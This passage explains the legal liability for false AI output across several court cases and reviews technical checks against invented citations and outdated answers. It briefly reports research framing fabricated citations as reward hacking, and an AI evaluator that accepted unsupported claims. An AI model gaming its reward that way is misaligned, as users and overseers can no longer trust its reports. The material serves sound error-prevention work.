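When a court fines a lawyer for citing invented cases, the client gets nothing from the fine. To recover a loss, the client has to sue for professional negligence (called malpractice in the United States). The client must show that the lawyer owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent lawyer, and thereby caused the loss. A lawyer who never looked up the cited case will struggle to defend the failure, because checking takes minutes, while one who cited a case that a higher court had overruled the day before would have a better defense.

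Causation is often the hardest part to prove. Roberto Mata's lawyers cited fake decisions, but the judge dismissed Mata's claim because he filed it too late, so an honest brief would probably have lost too. Affable Avenue lost its case because of its lawyer's filings, but it would generally have to show that its defence would otherwise have succeeded.

A consultancy's client can instead sue for breach of contract by showing that the report fell short of what the contract promised. An outsider who invested money relying on the report would find it harder to win, because courts in many countries limit a writer's liability to people the writer knew would rely on the work for a purpose the writer also knew about.

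### The company that deployed the assistant

Jake Moffatt won damages from Air Canada by proving negligent misrepresentation. A customer might also sue for breach of contract if the assistant's promise became part of the sale. In some countries a consumer group can sue even if no customer has lost anything, as one did against the German company Aesthetify.

Aesthetify offers cosmetic treatments, and its directors are doctors known as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025, its website's chatbot answered yes when asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In two more replies, it gave them specialist titles that don't exist. Neither man has completed any specialist training. A consumer association demanded that the company sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims, with a penalty for any breach. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and had it fixed, but didn't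 sign.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company on 12 May 2026. German law prohibits misleading claims about a business's qualifications if they could influence a customer's decision. The association didn't have to prove that anyone had booked a treatment because of the answers, or that Aesthetify had been careless. The judges rejected each of the company's main defences:

| Aesthetify's argument | The court's reply |
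|---|---|
| The chatbot works autonomously, so its answers are not the company's conduct | It is a technical means of talking to customers, and the company had enough control over it |
| An outside firm built it, using only company texts that contained no false titles | The company answers for its contractor, and both should have expected this question |
| People know that AI makes mistakes and would also read the doctors' profiles | Many people trust a computer's answer more, and the company would hardly have installed a chatbot that its customers distrusted |

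The judges held Aesthetify's quick repair against it. The company had instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally about specialist titles and added a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The judges took this as proof that the company could control the chatbot and could have done the same before launch. That reasoning is strongest for obvious questions, such as a cosmetic surgery patient asking about a doctor's training, because filters are much harder to write for questions nobody has thought of. The court left open what would happen if a user had provoked the false answer with a leading question.

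DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Hamm and Air Canada decisions as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to ordinary web pages. But Moffatt had to prove negligence and a loss to receive compensation, while the association obtained a ban on the statements and €260 for its warning letter without having to prove either. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the Hamm ruling was not final as of June, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

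### What Google's AI Overviews said about two publishers

The two companies harmed in the Munich case, a publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond, had not asked the assistant anything. The regional court's judgment (LG München I, 2026) describes what appeared on 20 January 2026 after a search for the shop's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested.

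The AI Overview began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices. According to the Overview, the business lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanded money from people who had already paid, ignored letters and kept changing its name. The Overview also advised readers on how to resist the business's demands. Another version six days later added that the business sent unexpected bills for business listings or "premium packages" after supposed phone calls that many customers could not remember.

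The system had mixed up the publishers with other companies. Both versions cited a law firm's warning that was about a different business and did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they also used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The Overview later changed and warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious firm.

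### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

German law distinguishes between direct and indirect responsibility for an unlawful statement. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that courts have long treated search engines as indirectly responsible. An operator that only lists links becomes liable once someone tells it about an obvious violation. But the Munich judges held Google directly responsible, and direct responsibility requires no proof of fault.

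They pointed out that the Overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings. Above all, it contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google is responsible for the result because it offers the system and only it can influence the algorithms.

Google relied on earlier Federal Court of Justice decisions about search results and autocomplete. The higher court had reasoned that people could not use the internet without search engines, and that an operator cannot investigate every site it lists. LG München I replied that people can manage without an AI summary, and that Google can compare a summary with the pages behind it. It also reasoned that the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims. If Google only had to remove obvious violations, victims of less obvious ones would therefore have nobody to sue.

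At the hearing, Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a speaker normally remains liable for a false statement even if further research could disprove it. They compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page. Under German press law, a publisher is responsible for a headline that is a complete statement, because many people read no further. The Overview also contained a complete statement, and it contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link themselves.

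Google also invoked freedom of expression. The court accepted that "known for dubious business practices" was an opinion, which German law protects even when it is unreasonable, but this opinion rested on a false connection to other companies. The judges also gave it less weight because it was produced by an algorithm and wasn't a person's conviction. Google had to show that damaging factual claims were true, and customer reviews by unknown users were not enough.

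The judges did not decide whether an operator might have to check a summary only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm commentary, suggests that this part of the ruling may matter more to search companies than the rest. They may have to compare every disputed summary with its sources, even when the violation isn't obvious, which could be a lot of work. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis in which AI Overviews were right 91% of the time, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers.

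### What the injunction orders and where the appeal stands

The court banned eight kinds of claim about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary, in the form in which they had appeared. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000, or up to six months' detention for the company's managers. The ban is not limited to Germany. Google must also pay 80% of the court costs.

The publishers lost on two points. They had not disproved that they worked with a debt collector, and the judges did not consider the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it. Another statement they wanted banned did not appear in either Overview.

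The injunction is interim, so the court decided on documents and sworn statements without a full trial, and it awarded no damages. Google argued that the texts had already disappeared, but the judges replied that the algorithms might produce them again and that Google had not signed a binding promise. A newspaper can comply with such an order by deleting an article, but Google has to prevent a model from generating the claims again.

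Google said on 12 June that it would appeal. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) quotes Google calling the mistakes "specific and narrow errors". Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported that the ruling was not yet final, and PPC Land's later analysis of the written judgment, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, still described it as open to appeal.

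### How OpenAI won in Georgia

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Two years earlier, the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarised passages he pasted in from the complaint. When he gave it only a link, it first replied that it could not open the link. It then produced a summary in which the group accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, although the real lawsuit had nothing to do with him.

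Judge Tracie Cason dismissed Walters's defamation claim before trial, on three separate grounds:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact. OpenAI's terms and the ChatGPT website warned of errors, and the chatbot had told Riehl that the lawsuit was newer than its knowledge cutoff. Riehl had worked out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and never published it.
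- **Fault.** Walters could not show that OpenAI had been careless. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done differently, and Cason refused to treat the release of an imperfect chatbot as negligence in itself. As a public figure, he also had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk.
- **Damage.** Walters admitted that the text had not harmed him. He had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which ruled out punitive damages under Georgia law.

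The warnings helped OpenAI on the first two grounds, but the case would have failed on the third even without them. The case is therefore weak evidence that a small-print warning protects a developer.

### Does the difference come from the law, the facts or the product?

| | Munich publishers | Walters |
|---|---|---|
| What they asked for | An order to stop | Money |
| Did they need to prove fault? | No | Yes |
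| Who read the statement? | Anyone who made the search | One journalist, who didn't believe it |
| Did they complain first? | Yes, and a similar text appeared eight days later | No |
| What did the user see? | A direct "Yes" with no warning in the text | Several warnings, some in the same conversation |

The law explains much of the difference. Walters needed evidence of carelessness, while the publishers could get an injunction without any. They would have needed to prove fault in Germany too if they had asked for damages.

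The facts matter as well. If the publishers had sued in Georgia, Google's slow response to their complaints would have been some evidence of negligence, which Walters lacked, but they would still have needed evidence of harm. If Walters had sued in Munich, the judges might have paid less attention to general warnings about AI, but he would have struggled to explain why he needed an urgent order against a text that one sceptical person had seen.

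The type of product matters mostly because it affects what readers expect. An AI Overview appears unrequested at the top of a search page, while Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot and kept pressing for a summary after it responded that it could not provide one. If Google's warning had been in the text, it might have weakened the Munich court's comparison with a front page.

German courts do not all agree either. Vetrugno sees the Munich ruling as converging with the Hamm decision and earlier rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg. But the Frankfurt court accepted such liability only in principle, and dismissed the case because the summary was not false, as PPC Land notes. Vetrugno also leaves out a Berlin court's decision of 1 June 2026, four days after Munich's. Grünecker reports that the Berlin court refused to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial statements, because users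 understand that they come from other websites. The Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, so it doesn't directly contradict a ruling on reputation, but the two courts assumed very different things about what ordinary users believe.

American developers might have a further defence in Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI* argues that the law doesn't protect a company whose own program produces accusations from text that contains none. The Munich court made a similar point about claims found in no source. The argument would be less persuasive where a summary accurately repeats a falsehood from someone else's page.

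### What the EU's new product liability rules leave out

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly makes software a product, including online software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A manufacturer is liable even if it is not at fault when a defect causes certain kinds of damage. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the person shows it is likely.

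The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and loss of data, unless the data is used for any professional purpose. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation, so it would not apply to Moffatt's overpaid fare, a fine for citing invented cases or the harm to the Munich publishers. People can still sue for these under national law.

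Suppose Northwick's assistant tells Dana to use the wrong charger, and the battery catches fire and burns down her garage. She might have a claim under the directive. If the assistant instead tells her that the old three-year warranty still applies, and she has to pay for a repair in the third year, she has lost only money and would need another legal basis for a claim.

Even the garage claim could fail. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The new directive's introduction also states that information is not a product. Dana would have to argue that the software was defective because it generated dangerous advice, and a manufacturer would reply that her complaint is about information.

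Developers have another defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. They can hardly use it for hallucinations in general, which are well known, but might try it for an unusual failure. The Commission proposed a separate law to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What American regulators can do about deceptive claims

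The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers about something that matters to their decisions, even if it can't prove they meant to. In 2024, it accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

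State attorneys general have similar powers. In the same year, Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state considered probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculates any such figure.

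Both cases concerned what a company claimed about its product. A developer that openly admits a high error rate gives a regulator fewer grounds for action, even if its assistant misleads more people. A deployer is more exposed, because if its assistant tells a customer a false refund rule, that statement may itself be deceptive. But regulators pursue only a few cases, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling reduced the FTC's power to recover customers' money.

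### A lawsuit over an invented case, and proposed laws

In March 2026, the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago. According to the complaint, a woman who had settled a disability claim used ChatGPT to try to reopen it and to write dozens of filings, one of which cited a nonexistent case. The insurer accuses OpenAI of encouraging her to break the settlement, abusing the court process and practising law without a licence. It wants compensation for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI says the claim has no merit.

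Like Avianca in the *Mata* case, Nippon Life paid lawyers to answer filings based partly on fabricated material. It is trying to recover the cost from the developer, OpenAI, instead of the person who filed them. OpenAI can argue that she decided what to file, and that its terms told her not to rely on ChatGPT for legal advice. Nippon Life's best reply is that a developer can foresee that people without lawyers will rely on it for that anyway.

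Lawmakers have started to address some of these defences. Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Aesthetify's main argument would therefore fail in California too. The AI LEAD Act, which two US senators introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A New York bill from the same year would stop companies from disclaiming liability when their chatbots' wrong information costs users money. The bill would apply to the company that runs the chatbot but not to a developer that only licenses the technology to that company.

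### Should an assistant count as its deployer's agent?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in June 2026 that the law should treat an AI assistant as the agent of whoever deploys it. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf. If a Northwick shop employee promises Dana a refund, the company generally has to honour it if she could reasonably believe the employee had authority to promise it. Applying the same rule to software would spare customers from having to prove how a model works or who was careless. It would also give the deployer a reason to limit what its assistant can promise, and would stop a company from saving money on staff while passing the cost of mistakes to customers.

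One objection to applying agency law to AI assistants is that it was developed for people. An agent agrees to act for someone, owes them loyalty and can be sued personally. A model can do none of this. The American Law Institute's standard summary of agency law describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The Hamm court reached a result similar to agency without calling it that, by treating the chatbot as a tool under the company's control.

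Treating an assistant like an employee could give the company that deploys it a new defense. Employers sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee went far beyond the job, and a company might argue the same about an assistant that invented a policy. An employer's liability also normally depends on the employee having done something wrong, so in a negligence case a court would have to decide whether software can be careless. Treating the assistant as a tool avoids both problems.

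Agency also fits some uses better than others. It is easy to see Northwick's assistant as working for Northwick, but when a lawyer asks ChatGPT for cases, it could be working for the lawyer or for OpenAI. If only the deployer is responsible, a developer whose model invents refund rules for thousands of small shops may never pay for the resulting losses, unless the shops can recover them by contract.

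### Contracts and insurance

Contracts usually make that difficult. In its consumer terms, OpenAI tells people not to treat output as their only source of truth, and generally limits its liability to $100 or the amount the person paid over the past year, whichever is higher. Business contracts often make the customer responsible for checking output, exclude lost profits and limit the developer's liability to a year's fees. If Northwick pays $6,000 a year for its model and a fault in the model costs it $40,000, Northwick would bear at least $34,000 of the loss under such a limit. Many developers promise to cover business customers against copyright claims, but that promise doesn't extend to false statements.

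A fair argument for leaving some of the risk with Northwick is that it knows its own refund rules and decides what the assistant may answer. That argument is weaker for faults that only the developer can see or fix, and a small shop has little power to negotiate. The limits also bind only those who agreed to them, and the Munich publishers had no contract with Google covering the Overviews. Manufacturers also cannot use a contract to exclude liability under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

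A company's insurance may not cover false statements by its AI assistant. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a company's general liability policy, while a narrower one removes cover only for harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies covering professional mistakes and company directors. A firm that relies on its existing policy to cover its chatbot therefore needs to check for such exclusions at renewal.

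Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. For example, the policy might cover claims resulting from a fall in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85%, but it might never pay out if the accuracy stayed at 95%.

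## Which technical checks reduce invented references and outdated answers?

Contracts and insurance often leave losses with whoever suffers them, so it is better to catch errors before anyone relies on them. Even rare errors add up over a long document. If each of 40 references has a 1% chance of being invented, the chance of at least one invented reference is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. A check that catches 90% of invented references cuts the risk per reference to 0.1% and the risk for the whole list to 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%.

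This calculation treats each reference as a separate risk and leaves out false alarms. If the same check also flags 5% of real references, the average list would get about two false alarms. Someone would have to investigate every flag, and about 85% of them would point to real work.

### Looking a reference up

Bienz and colleagues used a fairly simple pipeline to find the 38 untraceable titles in their conference papers:

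1. Software extracts the text of a PDF and finds the bibliography.
2. It splits the bibliography into entries, and each entry into title, authors, venue and any DOI.
3. It searches six catalogues, including Crossref and OpenAlex.
4. It accepts only a perfect match. Otherwise it prints the closest record and highlights the differences.
5. A person checks what is left, if necessary by opening the journal at the cited pages.

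This leaves five to ten references per paper to check by hand. The pipeline contains no AI, partly because conferences often forbid reviewers from using it.

The pipeline in *CiteAudit* uses language models to read the PDF and compare records. It first searches references it has already verified, then the web, and checks Google Scholar and publishers' pages only if the web results are inconclusive. On 467 faulty and 2,889 correct references from real manuscripts, it caught 95% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct ones. GPTZero's commercial checker caught 72% and wrongly flagged 47%. The same team built the *CiteAudit* pipeline and the test, so an independent trial might find lower accuracy.

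In that test, GPT-5.2 flagged none of 3,586 correct references taken from official records, but it flagged 48% of the correct references from real manuscripts, where details are often missing or oddly formatted.

Free tools have the same problem. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tried five of them on 104 hand-checked references from three documents. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 faulty references, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good ones but missed 15 faulty ones.

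Many false alarms occur because the catalogues don't cover the cited work. Partly for this reason, automatic lookup in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. The researchers therefore had a model with web search re-examine the 31,980 references that the lookup had not confirmed. Naser also had a model search the web for 75 references with no match in three catalogues, and eight turned out to be real.

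Naser suggests filtering references without a catalogue by asking several models the same question and keeping the references they agree on. Titles that at least three models cited had a close match in the databases 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for titles that only one model cited. Asking one model three times works similarly. References that appeared at least twice matched 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared once. However, the filter favours famous papers and discards real but obscure ones.

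### Why most flags point to real references

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested checkers in *HALLMARK* on entries with 14 kinds of fault, from invented papers to real papers listed with the wrong venue. The first two columns of figures below show their results. The last column applies those rates to a collection in which 2% of references are faulty, a share they consider realistic for a conference.

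| Checker | Faulty references flagged | Good references flagged | Flags for each real fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only whether the DOI works | 21.8% | 4.3% | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without search | 47.6% | 5.0% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without search | 90.6% | 15.4% | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without search | 91.1% | 70.2% | 39 |
| GPT-5.1 with catalogue searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 25 |
| Two-stage check | 99.0% | 3.7% | 3 |

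If Claude Opus 4.7 checked 1,000 references, 20 of them faulty, it would flag 18 of the faulty ones and about 151 of the 980 good ones.

Access to catalogues helped the models catch more faults, but it more than tripled Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate. The models tended to flag a reference when a single catalogue had no match, and real papers are often missing from at least one catalogue. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if every catalogue lacks it or the details contradict each other, and sending the rest to a person.

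The two-stage check in the last row uses a rule-based program, bibtex-updater, to settle the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. The researchers developed that program alongside the test, so they treat its score as an upper limit.

Recent papers cause more false alarms. GPT-5.1 without search wrongly flagged 41.1% of correct references from 2021 to 2023 and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025, probably because it had not seen many of the newer papers in training. The hardest errors to catch were real papers listed with another paper's authors, and titles that differed from the real one by a word or two.

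A high detection rate for fabricated references means little unless the tester also reports how often the tool flags real ones. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that flagged 94 of 100 confirmed fabrications from NeurIPS 2025 papers. The test included no real references, so a program that flagged every reference would have scored 100.

### Replacing the details instead of checking them

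Software can fetch the correct details for corrupted citations. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool called clibib that takes a DOI or similar identifier and returns the publisher's record without using a language model. They tested it on the papers from their study of reference entries in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists.

The clibib tool was tested in two ways. In the first, the model could call clibib while it searched the web. This raised the share of correct fields from 80.9% to 85.3% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 4.8% of previously correct fields got worse. In the second, the model wrote its entry first, separate software fetched the record and compared titles, and the model then revised its entry without search tools. Across three models, correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5% and fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%, while only 0.8% of previously correct fields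 got worse.

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that separating searching from revising helps. That is plausible, but the second method had another advantage. Its software looked up each paper by its known web address or DOI, while in the first method the model had to find the identifier itself. The researchers also used clibib to build much of their answer key, which probably favours both methods.

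More than a fifth of the entries still contained an error. The second method fully repaired 57.9% of entries with one or two wrong fields, but only 2 of the 14 entries in which the model had described a different paper. In the first method, about 11% of lookups found no record. The figure was 18% for AI papers, many of which appear at workshops or as preprints.

### Checking that the source supports the claim

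A support-checker splits an answer into claims and uses a model to judge whether the cited passage supports each one, as the automated judge in HalluHard did. Support is often a matter of degree, so *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, first establishes that a source exists, then checks separately whether the report describes it faithfully, including conditions and exceptions, and whether it supports the particular point. The last check is needed because a real judgment on the right topic may establish something narrower than the point it is cited for.

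Some AI checkers come close to human judgement. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported claims that one human annotator identified, and GPT-5.2 missed one. They wrongly flagged between three and five of 55 supported claims. However, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a second annotator had accepted in a different sample.

The results were weaker on legal answers and research reports. The checker in *GANDR* (2026) caught 87.5% of the legal claims that two law-trained annotators considered faulty, and 80.2% of its flags were right. Faulty claims were far more common in the sample than they would be in ordinary answers, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of flags in everyday use. The test also couldn't detect claims that the software had dropped when it split up the answer.

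*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared an AI evaluator's judgments with those of 15 researchers on 80 claims from AI-written reports. The evaluator agreed with the researchers 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, it had accepted a claim that the researchers rejected. A company that relied on such an evaluator would probably underestimate its AI's error rate.

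The measured rate of unsupported citations can depend heavily on the checker. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers, and the share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Much of the difference came from how strict the checkers were. On 208 claims with human labels, a small model called AttrScore accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the supported claims but caught 92% of the unsupported ones. The two models performed about equally well when compared at the same rate of catching unsupported claims.

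Goo and colleagues propose using human labels to set how strict the citation checker is. Suppose people have identified 99 unsupported citations, and the checker scores each on how well the source seems to support the claim. To catch at least 90% of unsupported citations, the rule takes the 90th-lowest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, and flags every new citation that scores at or below it. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being flagged.

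This holds for any checker, but a poor one will also flag many good citations. It holds only if the new errors resemble the labelled ones, so a threshold set on biology papers might miss far more than 10% of unsupported citations in legal briefs.

### Answering only from supplied documents

A deployer can instruct an assistant to answer only from documents it retrieves and to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software can then catch false quotations with a simple text search of the document. The reader can compare each claim with its quotation without opening the source.

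Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models this way on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes. Every model received the same sections of four official guidelines. Software checked that each quotation appeared in its source, apart from small differences in formatting, and an AI judge decided whether the quotation supported every part of the claim. These are the results for six of the models:

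| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most of Claude Opus 5's unsupported claims came from quoting too little rather than from invention, since the sections it had read usually contained enough evidence for them. If Northwick's assistant tells Dana that the warranty covers her battery and charger for two years, and quotes "batteries are covered for two years", the quotation supports only the claim about the battery. Dana still has to open the page to check the charger, which the quotation was supposed to make unnecessary.

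All 222 questions had an answer in the guidelines, so the test doesn't measure what models do when the documents don't contain the answer. It also can't detect outdated answers, because an assistant that quotes Northwick's old three-year warranty word for word would pass every stage.

### What abstention costs

The assistant can abstain when the documents contain no answer or when the model's confidence in its answer is low. An abstention threshold is the confidence level below which the assistant abstains. Suppose Northwick's assistant gets 100 questions. Its confidence is at least 90% on 60 of them, and it would answer 57 of those correctly. It would answer 24 of the other 40 correctly.

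| Setting | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 81 | 19 | 0 |
| Answer only at 90% confidence or above | 57 | 3 | 40 |

The threshold prevents 16 wrong answers but also withholds right answers from 24 customers. The trade-off can be much better on harder questions. In the comparison by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini in its more cautious setting avoided more than nine wrong answers for every right one it gave up.

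References that a tool leaves undecided still need checking. In tests by Kim and colleagues, bibtex-updater returned no result for 14% of references. It caught 99.2% of the faulty ones among the rest, but the overall catch rate falls to 82.0% if a user assumes that every undecided reference is fine.

An assistant can also abstain because it lacks evidence rather than confidence. The fact-checking system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) accepts a verdict of "supported" only if the model has identified a supporting passage with a confidence of at least 0.6 and reported that the evidence covers the claim. If passages disagree, the verdict must acknowledge the conflict. The program replaces a verdict that fails these checks with "not enough information". A rule like this could stop Northwick's assistant from choosing between a returns page that gives 14 days and a list of questions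 that gives 30.

Confidence thresholds are much less effective against outdated answers because a model's confidence can be as high for an outdated fact as for a current one, as Elbadry and colleagues found.

### Keeping old documents away from new questions

Preventing outdated answers depends mostly on how the deployer manages its documents. Document version control means recording every version of a document, when it applies, and what replaced it. Suppose Northwick's two-year warranty took effect on 1 March 2026. When staff publish the new page, they add an end date of 28 February to the old one, link the two, and remove the old page from the index the assistant normally searches.

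Deleting an old page is the surest way to stop an assistant from retrieving it, but Northwick needs to keep this one because a customer who bought a bike in January 2026 still has a three-year warranty. The old page should stay in an archive, and the assistant should choose between the versions by purchase date. Law has the same problem. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) cite research in which a search of a collection containing only current laws returned the wrong version of a provision. They also mention LegalRuleML, a format for encoding legal rules that records separately when a rule is in force and when it applies.

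An expiry date works well when staff know when something will end, such as a Black Friday price. A warranty policy has no known end date, so its page needs a review date instead. If nobody confirms the page by that date, the assistant stops using it, so a forgotten review leads to an unanswered question rather than a wrong answer.

The text given to the model should also state the period for which it is valid. In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, large models nearly always applied a stated end date, while putting newer documents first helped only modestly.

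Updating the text is harder to automate. Shah and colleagues cite a study in which language models merged amendments into statutes. The merged text was exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments, so a person still needs to read the new version.

### Can an AI judge tell whether a document is current?

Some companies use a second model, called an AI judge, to check an answer before the user sees it. In November 2026, Shah and colleagues tested whether such judges detect that an answer cites a replaced document. They used 48 replacements among RFCs, the numbered technical standards for the internet. The publisher of RFCs records which document replaced which.

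For example, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821 as the standard for sending email in 2008. For each replacement, the researchers wrote four matched answers to a question about which document applied on a given date:

| Answer cites | Correct? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The old document, for a date after its replacement | No | The error to catch |
| The new document, for the same date | Yes | Exposes a judge that objects to everything |
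| The old document, for a date before its replacement | Yes | Exposes a judge that objects to anything old |
| An older document that a newer one updated but didn't replace | Yes | Exposes a judge that objects whenever something newer exists |

The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence mentioning that one had replaced the other. They got credit for rejecting an answer only if they gave the replacement as their reason.

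In a pilot, the controls showed that Qwen 2.5 32B hardly used the dates. It caught 42 of the 48 errors but also rejected 43 of the 48 controls, which were correct answers that cited an old document for an earlier date. The four judges in the main test rarely rejected such answers.

When the researchers also supplied a correct record of replacements, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. A simple program that looks documents up in the record would catch all 48. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. This table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught:

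| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | The same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with an incomplete record than with none, and usually accepted the wrong answer without comment. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help the judges catch the errors they had caught without a record. With a warning, three of the judges caught them again, but they also raised false alarms again. GPT-5.5, when given the warning, wrongly rejected 8 of the 48 answers that cited an updated document, the same number as without any record.

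So a judge adds little when the record is complete, and an incomplete record can keep it from detecting the gaps. Running the lookup separately and showing the judge only the documents may work better, but the study did not test that combination.

The judges also had an easier task than they would in most companies. They always received the newer document, and a new RFC often repeats the old one's title and much of its abstract. Northwick's judge couldn't identify the 2026 warranty if the search returned only the 2024 page.

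### When people catch errors and when they don't

Experts often miss invented references when they haven't been asked to check for them. Kim and colleagues report that 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 contained fabricated citations that had passed peer review. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* reports that checks on the final versions of papers accepted at ACL 2026 found more than 100 that cited non-existent literature. Reviewers have limited time and mostly spend it on the argument and the results.

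People do much better with a short list of suspicious references and the closest catalogue record for each, as in the last step of the pipeline that Bienz and colleagues used. Too many false alarms can undo this advantage, because a reviewer who finds that ten flagged papers in a row are real may check the eleventh less carefully. A wrong flag can also harm an honest author, so Kim and colleagues advise treating a flag as a reason to check the reference, not as proof that it was invented.

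People also find it harder to judge whether a source supports a claim. The two law-trained annotators in *GANDR* gave the same label to only 88.5% of claims, even though they assessed each one carefully.

Ordinary readers may not check citations at all. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often took the presence of citations as proof. A human reviewer who sees only a fluent answer with a row of links is therefore a weak safeguard. Showing the quoted passage beside the claim at least makes it quick to compare them.

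In customer service, human review usually means handing the conversation to an employee. This makes sense when, for example, no document answers the question, documents conflict, the customer disputes the answer, or the decision involves a lot of money. In the abstention example above, 40 of 100 customers would need an employee, so the threshold also determines how many staff Northwick has to pay.

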